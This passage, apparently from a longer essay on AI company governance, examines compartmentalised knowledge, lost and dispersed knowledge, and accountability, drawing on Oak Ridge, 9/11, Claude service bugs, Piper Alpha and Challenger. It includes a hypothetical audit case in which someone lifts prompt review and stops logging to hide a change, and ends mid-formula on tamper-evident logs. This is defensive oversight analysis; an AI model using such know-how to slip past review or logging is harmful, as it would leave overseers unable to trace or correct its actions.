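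The Army knew roughly how much purified uranium a bomb needed and had concluded that the plant would never hold that much. It did not know that water slows neutrons, the particles that drive the reaction, and makes them far more effective. Feynman says that in water, about a hundredth as much uranium could start a reaction that would kill people nearby.

J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, told Segrè to inspect the whole plant while two groups calculated how much material could safely be in one place. Feynman then took the results to Oak Ridge and found that the danger was worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed boxes of uranium in one room but had missed others on the far side of the wall. The plant could fix the problem simply by adding cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions and moving the boxes further apart.

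The colonel in charge wanted Feynman to give the staff these rules without explaining the physics. Feynman answered that people could not follow the rules without understanding them, and that Los Alamos would otherwise not accept responsibility for the plant's safety. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed. Engineers at Oak Ridge then started making their own calculations and redesigning the plant.

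The Army officials who kept the physics from Oak Ridge did not realise that it affected how to store uranium, so they never weighed this danger against the need for secrecy. The staff at Oak Ridge did not know enough to ask. The danger was discovered only because a visitor who knew the physics saw the tank. The case is good evidence that need-to-know rules can hide a danger from the people on both sides of a boundary.

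Feynman's story is weaker evidence that the staff needed the full explanation. Rules about cadmium and spacing might have been enough, but nobody tried them alone. The story also doesn't show how many secrets the Army protected by withholding information from Oak Ridge. Feynman published it in 1976, about thirty years after the events, as an entertaining reminiscence in which he plays a leading part. The US National Park Service confirms that he worked briefly on nuclear safety at Oak Ridge, which supports the outline of the story but not the conversations in it.

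Feynman also gives a rare figure for how much secrecy slowed work. At Los Alamos, a group of young Army technicians ran calculations on IBM machines without knowing what the numbers meant, and finished three problems in nine months. Oppenheimer then got permission for Feynman to tell them about the bomb. They began inventing better methods and working at night without supervision, and finished nine problems in the next three months, nine times their earlier rate. But Feynman had also just replaced a leader who had stopped supervising them, and the group had learned to run two or three problems at once. Knowing the purpose probably helped a good deal, but it is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

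Los Alamos was more open than the rest of the project. Oppenheimer insisted on weekly meetings where its leading scientists could exchange ideas. In *Documents from Restricted Data*, the historian Alex Wellerstein describes a memo in which Oppenheimer sought a middle ground between the free exchange that most scientists wanted and Groves's strict compartments. This openness had risks. One of the scientists, Klaus Fuchs, was a spy who used his car to carry secrets to Santa Fe. Feynman, a friend who once borrowed the car, did not suspect him.

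### What the CIA and the FBI did not tell each other

*How to Do It?*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, objects that the need-to-know rule assumes "it is possible to know, in advance, who will need to use the information". The Commission also found that American agencies had more reasons to withhold information than to share it, because officials risked punishment for sharing too much but not for sharing too little.

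The 9/11 Commission Report describes a meeting in New York on June 11, 2001. An FBI analyst, called "Jane" in the report, showed surveillance photographs to FBI agents investigating the bombing of an American warship, the USS Cole. One of the men in the photographs was Khalid al Mihdhar, who later took part in the September 11 attacks. A CIA analyst at the meeting, "Dave", knew that Mihdhar had an American visa and that an associate of his had flown to Los Angeles. He also knew that a source had placed Mihdhar with a man who had helped direct the Cole bombing.

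The agents asked why someone had taken the photographs. Jane had intelligence reports that would have interested them, but the reports carried a warning not to share them with criminal investigators without permission. Nobody asked Dave what he knew, and he did not volunteer it. He later said he was not authorised to answer the FBI's questions about CIA information. Jane said she had assumed he would speak up if he knew the answers. Mihdhar got a new visa two days later and flew to New York on July 4.

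In August the FBI began looking for Mihdhar. One of the Cole agents wanted to join the search, but Jane told him that the rules separating intelligence from criminal investigations did not allow it. The Commission concluded that she was mistaken and that everyone involved was confused about the rules. The agent could have searched under the existing Cole case, and the agency that owned the restricted information had already approved sharing it. The FBI assigned the search to a single agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead and had 30 days to begin.

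This is strong evidence that restrictions can block more than they were meant to. Staff who are unsure of the rules and fear punishment will tend to keep quiet. An AI company with dozens of compartments should expect the same, even if its written policy allows an engineer to report a danger to another team.

It is much weaker evidence that sharing would have prevented the attacks. The Commission thought that with more people and a different approach, investigators might have found Mihdhar and his associate, but that they would also have needed luck. Some of the failures had little to do with compartments. Several people at the CIA's Bin Ladin unit opened a cable about the associate's flight to Los Angeles in March 2000, and none of them acted on it. Sharing everything also has drawbacks. After the attacks, officials circulated almost every reported threat, however dubious, and White House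 staff spent much of their time sorting through the reports.

The 9/11 Commission wanted each report to start in a form that as many people as possible could read, with the details of its sources kept separate. A reader could then ask for more, and the system would allow or refuse the request under set rules and record who had looked. Chen received a similar summary, but the training team wrote it only after she asked. The Commission wanted the shareable version to exist from the start, so that people could find out there was something to ask about. An AI company could do this by publishing a short internal note for each technique, listing what the technique affects and when it fails, without explaining how it works.

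### The argument for compartments

The case for compartments depends on five claims, which are not equally strong.

1. Some techniques are worth protecting. This is easy to accept for a method that saves hundreds of millions of dollars or makes a weapon easier to build. It is harder to accept for one that rivals will discover within weeks. RAND leaves each company to decide which techniques qualify.
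2. Some of the people who know a technique will leak it, and the company can't tell in advance who they are. Fuchs supports this, and RAND thinks that employees planted by a foreign state would be difficult to detect. Many other leaks are careless, so screening for disloyalty would not prevent them.
3. People who know less can leak less. Compartments do limit how many techniques one person can give away. But each technique still has people who know all of it, and any of them could explain it over dinner.
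4. Most people can do their work without knowing what is in the other compartments. Oak Ridge seemed to be a good example until Segrè saw the tank.
5. The protection is worth more than the work it prevents. RAND's experts could not agree on this, and the answer probably differs from one technique to another.

A company that accepts all five claims has good reason to use compartments for its most valuable techniques. But the fourth claim is only about most people. Someone has to decide where the boundaries go, which requires knowing what is on both sides, and someone has to look for dangers that arise when two teams' work meets, as Segrè did. Even a strict system therefore needs a few people who can see into more than one compartment.

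### Who sees across, and what makes them safe

In RAND's scenario, several people work at the boundary between Chen's team and the training team. One person authorises the transfer, a researcher writes the summary, and at level 5 a security officer reviews it. The administrators who pass on Chen's request may know who is asking but not the technical content. They all help move an answer safely, but nobody has the job of noticing that Chen asked the wrong question. RAND also calls for independent assessors to test whether an intruder could get around each compartment's boundaries. Those assessors could report that the boundaries hold even if two teams are unknowingly building parts that fail together.

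At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer filled this gap. He knew enough physics to recognise the danger, could order an inspection of the whole plant, and knew which engineers at Oak Ridge had to hear the results. In an AI company, the equivalent might be a few senior researchers or safety engineers who are free to read any team's work and question its members. RAND's strictest rule, which applies to the most sensitive compartments, limits staff to one compartment or a closely related set, so a company that adopted it would need to make an exception for these people.

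Such people are an obvious target. Suppose 40 researchers each have an independent 1% chance of being a spy. If all of them can read everything, the chance that at least one spy has the complete set of techniques is 33%. If they are split into four compartments of ten, spies can assemble the complete set only if every compartment contains at least one, and the chance of that is about 0.008%. Adding two people who can read everything, with the same 1% chance each, raises it to 2%. Nearly all the remaining risk of losing the whole set then comes from those two, and the company can check two people far more thoroughly than 40. It should still expect some losses, because the chance that at least one compartment contains a spy remains about one in three.

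The people who can see across compartments should have as little power to act as possible. In the five-administrator example, these people could read about the model and its training but would hold none of the five powers, so they would have to persuade someone else to fix any danger they found. The 9/11 Commission proposed a partly similar arrangement for counterterrorism. A new centre would bring together all the intelligence and plan operations, while the existing agencies carried them out. The Commission still warned that the centre might "concentrate too much power in one place", since it would be planning other agencies' work.

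A company can also control where these people read. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish suggest that outside auditors work in secure rooms like those used for military secrets. Auditors would hand over their phones, have full access inside and take nothing out. A cheaper option is a locked-down laptop with no way to copy files. Either would make it hard to steal weights, but a reader could still remember a technique that takes three sentences to explain. Volkov et al. leave open whether a secure room would reduce an auditor's productivity by 20% or by a factor of ten. The loss may be smaller for someone who mostly reads and asks questions than for someone who builds models.

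Inconvenient rules tempt people to get around them. After the war, Feynman returned to Los Alamos, where a colleague needed to see every document to decide which ones to declassify. The originals were in a vault with armed guards. The colleague got tired of walking there, so he had all the documents copied and kept the copies in nine filing cabinets at his office. Feynman guessed that a scientist would choose a mathematical constant for the combination, and 27-18-28, the first digits of the number *e*, opened all nine cabinets.

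A log of everything these people read would help if someone outside the group checked it. The checker might notice that a reader had copied a whole library, but couldn't tell from the log that the reader had later described one document to a friend. The company should also have more than two such people. If it has only two and one leaves, the other may be the only person who understands the whole system for months, because a replacement has to learn what every compartment does before being much use.

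## Knowledge that fragments without anyone deciding it

Knowledge of a large system also fragments when nobody is trying to keep a secret. Engineers specialise, forget things and change jobs, and they add new parts faster than anyone can learn how the parts behave together. People then say that no one knows the whole system, a claim that can mean several things.

### Four ways not to know a system

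Suppose the model that the five administrators run starts giving garbled answers one morning, and Dev has to find out why.

In the mildest case, the knowledge needed to find a fault is dispersed. Dev understands the live prompt, Ana understands the weights file, and each knows to call the other. Neither could explain the whole system, but they can find the fault together.

The knowledge may instead be restricted. Someone has written a report that explains the fault, but Dev is not allowed to read it. Deliberate compartments and privacy rules both have this effect.

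It may also be lost. An engineer chose an odd setting two years ago, left the company and never wrote down the reason.

Or nobody may have studied the problem. The new prompt works with the old weights, and the new weights work with the old prompt, but the new prompt fails with the new weights, a combination nobody has run. Dev can't get the answer from a colleague or a document, so he has to experiment.

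A company that confuses these conditions will probably choose the wrong remedy. Giving every engineer access to every file would help with restricted knowledge, but it would not recover the lost reason for a decision or reveal an interaction that nobody has tested.

### Three faults in Claude at once

In August 2025 users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three bugs in the systems that serve the model.

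From August 5, one bug sent some short requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long ones. At first it affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4, a Claude model. On August 29 engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, and unintentionally misrouted many more short requests. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first, so some users got repeated poor answers while others noticed nothing.

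The original misrouting rate of 0.8% was low enough to miss. A random check of 100 requests would have had about a 45% chance of finding none misrouted (0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.45). Even a misrouted request might have received a decent answer, since Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

On August 25 Anthropic introduced a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips. The model occasionally produced text that made no sense in context, such as Thai or Chinese characters in reply to an English question. Engineers reversed the change on September 2.

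The remaining bug affected how Claude chooses the next token (a word or part of one), which it does by calculating a probability for each possible token and picking among the likely ones. In December 2024 engineers found that on Google's chips the software sometimes dropped the most likely token, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they fixed what they believed was the root cause, a mismatch in how precisely different steps handled numbers, and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper fault in a fast, approximate method for finding the most likely tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. The fault came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on. The engineers could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there too as a precaution.

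| Difficulty | Condition |
|---|---|
| Anthropic needed help from the engineers who had developed the approximate method | Dispersed, and Anthropic knew whom to ask |
| Complaints jumped on August 29, but nobody immediately connected them with the load-balancing change | Dispersed, but nobody knew whom to ask |
| Privacy controls kept engineers from many of the conversations that had gone wrong | Restricted |
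| A routine load-balancing change made a small routing error much larger | Unstudied |
| The December workaround was hiding a second fault | Unstudied |

None of these difficulties involved lost knowledge. The engineers who removed the workaround remembered why they had added it, but they did not know everything it did. Better notes from December would not have helped, because nobody had yet discovered the fault.

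The privacy controls protect users by limiting when engineers may read their conversations, especially ones that users have not sent in as feedback. Anthropic kept the controls and promised better tools for investigating the feedback that users send. This seems sensible, since the worst effect of the bugs was poor answers, but it means accepting slower diagnosis.

### Three changes to Claude Code

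A similar episode followed in spring 2026, this time in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again found three separate causes:

- On March 4 the company lowered the tool's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long periods of thinking could make the screen seem frozen. It reversed this on April 7 after users objected.
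- On March 26 it began deleting the model's older reasoning when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The deletion should have happened once, but a bug repeated it at every later turn, so Claude kept forgetting why it had chosen its approach. Engineers fixed this on April 10.
- On April 16 it added an instruction to the system prompt that limited final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. Together with other prompt changes, this made Claude worse at coding, and the company withdrew it on April 20.

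The first change was mostly a misjudgement of what users wanted, rather than a failure to understand the system. Anthropic's tests had shown that medium effort was slightly less intelligent but much faster, and the company preferred the speed.

The deletion bug arose from an unstudied interaction between the tool's handling of past messages, the interface to the model, and the model's extended reasoning. It passed several human and automated code reviews, as well as automated tests. An AI reviewer later found it when Anthropic supplied code from the related repositories. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce. One ran only inside the company, and the other changed how the tool displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most sessions. Engineers took more than a week to confirm the cause.

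The prompt change had passed several weeks of internal tests. When engineers later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one test showed a 3% drop.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that Anthropic staff missed the problems partly because they were using different builds of the tool. Anthropic has promised that more staff will use the exact public version. That should catch some faults, but might not have caught the deletion bug, which staff missed even when they tested public builds.

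In both episodes, changes that affected different users at different times looked from outside like a vague general decline. Three changes that can each be on or off produce eight combinations, and ten produce 1,024. A company can't test every combination, but it can space changes out so that engineers can tell which one caused a new complaint. Anthropic promised to gradually roll out any change that might reduce the model's intelligence.

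The 2026 account does not list privacy rules among the difficulties. Some of the best evidence was on users' own computers. One user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that the model had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing code first. InfoQ notes that Anthropic's account does not confirm all of her analysis, though the symptoms fit.

After the 2025 bugs, Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and continuous checks on live systems, but its tests still failed to reproduce the 2026 problems at first. This doesn't prove that Anthropic broke its promises, because they mainly concerned the servers that run the model, while the new faults were in the product built around it. It does suggest that a company can fail to apply what it learned in one part of a system to another.

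### Fogbank and lost knowledge

The usual example of lost knowledge is Fogbank, a secret material in some American nuclear warheads. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, began a programme to refurbish the W76, a submarine-launched warhead, and needed to make Fogbank again. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the NNSA had kept few records of how it made the material in the 1980s. Almost all the staff who knew how had retired or left, and only a small pilot plant remained.

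Problems with Fogbank delayed the first refurbished warhead by a year and cost $69 million. Of that, $22 million went to solving the production problems, $23 million to developing a substitute, and $24 million to keeping an assembly plant ready until there were warheads to refurbish.

Bad management also explains much of the delay. The NNSA knew from the start that it lacked the expertise. It planned to open a new plant early, practise in the pilot plant and consider a substitute. But the new plant opened about a year late, and the agency did less pilot work than planned and shelved the substitute until 2007. GAO observed that the late opening matched the programme's delay almost exactly. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group, argued that poor planning and management mattered at least as much as the lack of trained staff.

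The NNSA denied having lost the knowledge. In its reply, which appears in full in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency said it "did not lose the recipe" and blamed the difficulties on the closed plant and the retirements. The dispute is partly about what counts as knowing how to make something, since a new team may have the written steps and still lack the skill to carry them out.

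Fogbank also had a problem that the retired staff might not have been able to solve. The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* draws on a 2009 Los Alamos National Laboratory article, which explains that staff rebuilt the process from historical records and produced a material that was too pure. The warheads needed an impurity that the old process had left in, so the team had to change the new process to restore it. The original makers may never have known that the impurity mattered, in which case this knowledge was missing from the start.

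The same thing could happen with an AI model. Suppose a company's training data contains a messy collection of documents that happens to make the model better at following long instructions. If a new team cleans the data for the next model, that ability may get worse, and the team couldn't learn why from the records or from the previous team.

### Two permits for one pump

Dispersed knowledge can be more dangerous than lost knowledge if the people who need it don't know that it exists. On July 6, 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. The findings of the public inquiry led by the judge Lord Cullen, summarised in the Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005), centre on the platform's work permits, the forms that authorised maintenance jobs.

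Two permits covered work on the same pump, one for an overhaul and the other for testing its safety valve. Loss Prevention Bulletin (2018), a chemical engineers' journal, explains that the overhaul had not begun. A fitter had removed the valve for testing but couldn't get lifting equipment to put it back, so the crew left a blank plate over the open pipe and suspended the job until the next day. A supervisor returned the permit to the control room without telling the operators. At the change of shift, staff discussed the pump but not the valve, which nobody had mentioned in the control room or maintenance logs. The two permits did not refer to each other, and staff had probably filed them in different places.

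About three and a half hours later the other pump failed. The operators knew only about the overhaul, so they restarted the first pump. Gas escaped around the blank plate and exploded. This is only the most likely account of the cause, because investigators had little physical evidence and relied on eyewitnesses.

Several people on the platform knew about the missing valve, and no rule stopped the operators from asking them. But the operators had a permit that seemed to explain the pump's condition, so they had no reason to ask. An AI company has the same weakness if two engineers can open separate change tickets for one server without seeing each other's. Software could prevent this by listing every open ticket for a server before anyone restarts it.

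The managers of other platforms connected to Piper Alpha by pipelines knew that something was wrong and assumed they would get an order to shut down if necessary. The explosion had cut off communications from Piper Alpha, so no order came, and they took 30 to 60 minutes to shut down. They would have needed a rule to shut down when they lost contact.

Senior managers also misinterpreted silence. According to the Oil & Gas Journal (1990), Cullen criticised the operating company, Occidental, for treating the absence of reported problems as a sign that the permit system worked. Yet a senior technician had raised concerns at headquarters that year, and the company had already pleaded guilty in a case about a worker's death that involved a permit problem. The minister told Parliament that Cullen had found the underlying causes to be failures of communication and weak management control (Hansard,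 1990).

### What a team can know together

In the 1980s, the psychologist Daniel Wegner described how people rely on one another's memories, which he called transactive memory. In a couple, one partner may remember birthdays and the other car repairs, and each knows what to ask the other. A transactive memory consists of what each person remembers, a shared idea of who remembers what, and the conversations in which they pass information on. Dev and Ana have a transactive memory if Dev knows that Ana understands the weights.

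Wegner, Erber and Raymond tested the idea in 1991 with 59 dating couples, keeping some together and pairing the other participants with strangers. When pairs could divide a memory task as they liked, the couples remembered more than the strangers. When the experimenters told each partner which topics to remember, the couples did worse than the strangers, apparently because the imposed division clashed with the one they already had. A laboratory memory test on couples is only weak evidence about engineers, but it gives a company a reason to find out whom its staff already consult before it reassigns responsibilities.

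Edwin Hutchins, an anthropologist, argued in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995) that a team with its instruments can know things that none of its members knows. He studied navigators on a US Navy ship, where sailors on each side measured the directions of landmarks and telephoned them to a recorder, and a plotter drew the lines on a chart to find where they crossed. Neither the sailors nor the plotter could see both the landmarks and the chart.

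On one voyage the ship lost its main compass while entering harbour, and the team had to correct each bearing by hand. Over a few dozen calculations they settled, without planning it, into an efficient way of sharing the arithmetic. Hutchins's observations are good evidence that a group can organise its work better than any member could describe.

Whether a group "knows" more than its members is partly a question of definition. For safety, a team's knowledge matters only if it reaches the person about to act. The people on Piper Alpha collectively had the facts that would have prevented the explosion, but those facts did not reach the operators who restarted the pump.

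### How few departures would stall a project

A software project's truck factor measures how much it depends on a few people. It is the smallest number of developers who would have to be hit by a truck, or quit, before the project was in serious trouble. People worried about this dependence before the term existed. In 1994, a user of the programming language Python reported that the main objection to the language at a meeting was its dependence on its creator, Guido van Rossum.

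Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, estimated the number from the history of a project's files. They score each developer's claim to a file as

3.293 + 1.098 × FA + 0.164 × DL − 0.321 × ln(1 + AC),

where FA is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise, DL is the number of changes the developer made to it, and AC is the number that others made. Creating a file therefore counts as much as nearly seven later changes. A developer whose score is high enough, both absolutely and compared with the leading developer's, counts as an author of the file. The software then removes the developer with the most files, and repeats this until more than half of the project's files have no author left.

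Suppose a project has ten files. Ana is the only author of four, Ben of three, Chloe of two and Dev of one. If Ana leaves, six files still have an author. If Ben leaves too, only three do, so the truck factor is 2.

Of 133 popular open-source projects, 34% had a truck factor of 1 and 31% had a truck factor of 2. Linux had the highest, at 57. The estimates depend heavily on which files researchers count. Homebrew, a tool for installing software on Macs, had a truck factor of 250 with its thousands of contributed installation recipes counted and 2 without them.

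The researchers also asked developers whether losing the people identified would put their projects in trouble. Among the 57 projects with a clear answer, developers of 30 agreed at least partly and developers of 27 disagreed. Many of those who disagreed said that others could take over. That had already happened in two projects, while a third had lost its only main author and become almost inactive. A larger study, *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (2019), found that 315 of 1,932 popular projects had lost all their truck-factor developers, and that 128 of those survived because new developers took over.

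A low truck factor is probably more serious for a company's secret code, because there are no outside volunteers who might step in. The measure also treats all files alike, so a project could have a truck factor of 5 and still depend on one person who understands how it loads the weights. It assumes, too, that people understand the code they have submitted, which is doubtful when an AI model wrote it. *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models* (2025) examines how such code can distort these estimates.

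### Is a system unsafe if no one understands all of it?

Many people feel that a system must be unsafe if no one understands the whole of it. At least at the leading AI companies, it is true that no one understands the whole system. These companies are in a worse position than an oil company, because even the specialists responsible for a model cannot yet explain in detail how its weights produce its answers.

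The next assumption in the argument is that an organisation cannot understand what no single member understands. Hutchins's navigators are a counterexample, since they reliably found their position without any of them doing the whole job. The assumption holds only when people don't know whom to ask, aren't allowed to ask, or have nobody to ask.

Some of the gaps must also be dangerous. A system with 200 parts has 19,900 pairs of parts and more than 1.3 million groups of three, and no company will study them all. Most of these combinations are probably harmless, but the uranium stored at Oak Ridge was dangerous. The number of combinations also makes it unlikely that one brilliant engineer could make the system safe by learning all of it. The December workaround surprised the engineers who removed it, even though they knew its history.

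Finally, fragmented knowledge leads to disaster only if the hidden danger causes serious harm before anyone can correct it. Claude's bugs lasted for weeks, but engineers could restore an earlier version and users mostly lost time. The crew of Piper Alpha had no comparable way to reverse the failure. A model with a hidden flaw could fall between these cases, since its company can withdraw it but cannot recall copies already outside its control.

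The argument is too broad, but a narrower version is convincing: a system is unsafe if its parts can interact in ways nobody has studied and the harm could become irreversible before anyone notices. A company that accepts this should study interactions most closely around actions it can't undo, such as releasing weights or letting a model control physical equipment. This would do more good than trying to teach one person everything.

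### Handover, logbooks and rotation

The best evidence for any remedy comes from hospital handovers. In 2014 Starmer and colleagues published a study of I-PASS, a handover method for doctors, in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A doctor going off shift tells the next one how ill each patient is, gives a summary, lists what remains to be done and explains what might go wrong. The incoming doctor then repeats the main points back.

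Across nine children's hospitals and 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions after doctors adopted the method, and preventable injuries fell from 4.7 to 3.3. Handovers still took about two and a half minutes per patient.

The study compared the same hospitals before and after the change, without a control group, so something else may have improved at the same time. But injuries that doctors could not have prevented hardly changed, so a general improvement in care or a change in the patients is a less likely explanation. The programme also included training and observation, so a company that copied only the checklist would probably benefit less.

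The list of unfinished work might have helped on Piper Alpha, provided that the outgoing shift knew about the valve. An AI company's equivalent would list experiments still running, safeguards temporarily switched off, and workarounds that nobody should remove yet. ABS, a body that sets standards for ships and offshore platforms, notes that both shifts tend to rush the handover, one to go home and the other to start work, and cites the British safety regulator's advice to allow enough time. It also reports that BP did not require operators to pass on information between shifts at its Texas City refinery, where a fatal explosion occurred in 2005.

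A logbook can preserve details for people who join later. In 2022 Meta published the working log of OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters, along with the model's research paper. Engineers trained the model on 992 processors and recorded crashes, restarts and settings changes as they happened. The paper reports at least 35 manual restarts over two months because of hardware failures. A newcomer who read only a description of the final method would not learn how often the team had to intervene or which fixes it tried first.

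The OPT log is good evidence that a team can keep such a record during a difficult training run. It does not show that the record prevented mistakes, because there was no similar team without one for comparison. When Avelino and colleagues asked developers what would reduce the harm from losing key people, documentation came up 36 times, more than twice as often as anything else. But engineers can only write down what they notice. A log might have preserved some of the lost skill behind Fogbank, but probably not the role of the impurity. A detailed log could also help a thief copy the company's methods, so the company may have to restrict who can read it.

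Job rotation, in which people do each other's work, spreads knowledge and should raise the truck factor, but the evidence for its overall effect is mixed at best. In laboratory experiments in the 1990s, Moreland, Argote and colleagues found that groups that had trained together to assemble a radio did better than groups whose members had trained separately. The advantage disappeared when the experimenters moved trained people into new groups, because they no longer knew who was good at what. A company that rotates everyone at once could lose more shared knowledge than it gains, so it should probably move one or two people at a time.

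A job change can also undo separation of duties, so the company has to remove people's old permissions on the day they move, even though their former colleagues will still want to ask them questions.

American bank regulators recommend that staff in sensitive posts take at least two consecutive weeks away each year, mainly because many frauds need constant attention from the person committing them. An AI company could use the same kind of absence as a simple test of whether anyone else can do the job. If an employee's colleagues can't explain a setting while he is on holiday, they can write down the question and ask him when he returns.

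## Who answers for the system, and who can check all of it

An engineer can explain a setting to colleagues, but after a serious failure somebody has to work out what happened across several teams, and other people will want to know who should have prevented it. Dividing control makes it easier to find out who did each thing. But it can also involve so many people in a bad outcome that each can plausibly deny having caused it.

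### Two arguments about blame

People who think that divided access strengthens accountability can argue as follows:

1. Each sensitive act needs a permission that only a few named people hold, so a log can identify who performed it.
2. The company can ask that person for an explanation and discipline them if the explanation is bad.
3. People who expect this are more careful.

The opposing argument starts from the harm instead of the act:

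1. People are to blame for a harm only if they helped to cause it and were at fault, because they intended it, foresaw it or should have foreseen it.
2. When many people share the work, the harm would often have happened without any particular one of them.
3. Each of them saw only a part of the work, so nobody could have foreseen the whole.
4. Nobody is to blame, even though the organisation could have avoided the harm.

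Dennis Thompson, an American political theorist, described the difficulty of assigning responsibility when many people contribute to a decision as "the problem of many hands" in a 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials. He preferred to judge each official by what that person did and knew. He objected that blaming whoever is at the top ignores how much officials lower down decide for themselves, and that blaming everyone equally treats an official who fought a bad policy like one who pushed it through.

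Suppose Dev, one of the five administrators, adds an instruction to the live prompt that asks for shorter answers, and Chloe approves it. In the same week, Ana copies new weights to the servers. Unlike the old model, the new one drops safety warnings when it has to be brief, and a user takes a dangerous combination of medicines. All three people are correctly listed in the log, as they should be according to the first argument. But none of them did anything wrong on their own, and the harm came from using the new instruction with the new weights.

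The second premise is the weakest part of the argument against blame. Thompson rejected the excuse that someone else would have done the same, because everyone involved could use it. In 1985 the legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a test under which an act causes a harm if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to produce the harm. Suppose a release needs two approvals, and three managers all approve a faulty model. Under Wright's test all three caused the release, because each approval was a necessary half of a pair that was enough, even though any one manager could have refused without stopping it. A company therefore can't remove responsibility by collecting more approvals than it needs.

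The premise about foresight is stronger, since Dev had no way to know how Ana's new weights would handle his instruction. But ignorance excuses people only if they had no duty to find out. Thompson thought officials could be at fault for leaving a bad routine in place, even if they never foresaw the particular mistake it led to. People could know that untested combinations of prompts and weights sometimes misbehave without predicting the missing warnings. Whoever decides what the company tests before a release could have required a test of this combination. If nobody has that job, whoever divided up the jobs has to explain why.

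Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the problem to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). She described three further obstacles to accountability: people treat bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and companies claim ownership of software while refusing liability for it. One of her cases was the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients between 1985 and 1987. Its programmers had made errors, its engineers had replaced the mechanical safety locks of earlier models with software, and hospital staff had got used to its frequent error messages.

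Nissenbaum's remedies included strict liability, under which the producer pays for harm whether or not anyone was at fault. Victims are compensated without anyone having to find the guilty employee, and the producer has a reason to look for its own faults. But strict liability doesn't identify which decision to change, and a producer might find it cheaper to buy insurance than to improve.

The two arguments about blame are compatible, because one is about acts and the other is about outcomes. A company that wants someone to answer for both needs a log of who did what and a named owner for each release as a whole. The owner must be able to read both teams' plans, order a test and delay the release. Without those powers, the owner would be what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control. An xAI co-founder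 blamed an employee for the first unreviewed change to Grok's prompt, and that employee was arguably in a similar position.

### Structural secrecy

Even a powerful owner may not know about a danger that others have noticed. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, examines how this happened with the American space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing seven people. Rubber seals in one of its booster rockets failed in cold weather. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F. NASA managers challenged their data, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice. The officials who made the final decision to launch never heard about the argument.

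Vaughan used the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organisation's structure can keep information from people without anyone trying to hide it. Specialists can't easily judge one another's work, and each level of management passes a shorter summary to the next. Engineers had seen damage to the seals on flights before the Challenger disaster, but classed the risk as acceptable after each review. Senior officials received that classification with little of the doubt behind it. Vaughan concluded that managers had mostly followed NASA's rules.

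Critics object that Vaughan's theory makes it too easy to excuse the managers. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, had warned in writing six months earlier that a seal failure could cost lives, and the managers on the call that evening heard him argue against the launch. The theory better explains why top officials never heard the objection than why the managers who heard it went ahead. It still leaves room to blame those managers.

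In a separate 1990 study, Vaughan asked why NASA's safety overseers had not stepped in. The internal safety units knew the work but depended on the agency for staff and money. An outside advisory panel was more independent but had less time and relied heavily on what NASA told it. AI companies face the same difficulty, because their own auditors can see more but outsiders are freer to object.

### Reconstructing an event

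To find out what happened, either kind of auditor needs records from several teams that fit together. Suppose a hidden change to the five administrators' live prompt comes to light a month later, and an auditor finds three entries:

| Where | Time shown | Account | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt server | 14:02 | publish-tool | Publishes a new prompt |
| Permissions server | 14:05 | eli | Lets publish-tool skip review |
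| Log server | 14:10 | admin | Stops recording for ten minutes |

The prompt went live at 14:08, three minutes after Eli lifted the review and two minutes before the recording stopped. The prompt server's clock was six minutes slow, so the log put the prompt at 14:02, before Eli's change, which would mean his change could not have made a difference. If any clock may be wrong by up to three minutes, an auditor can't be sure of the order of two entries from different servers that are less than six minutes apart.

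Two of the accounts don't belong to a person, so the auditor needs separate records of who started the publishing tool and who was logged in as "admin". A dependency map would show which other systems feed text into the prompt and what else stops when recording stops. At Anthropic, for instance, the setting that turned off safety filters for some contractors also turned off the record of what the filters would have caught.

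Only Eli can explain why he lifted the review, and he may have been fixing a routine fault. The auditor therefore needs the authority to question him, his manager and any executive who gave the order. Without that authority, the auditor can work out what happened and when, but may never learn who wanted the prompt changed.

The auditor also has to know whether anyone has edited the logs. One method, which Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed for dating documents in 1991, links the entries with hashes, short fingerprints that change unpredictably when the text changes. If eᵢ is the i-th entry and H the function that makes fingerprints, then

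hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ).

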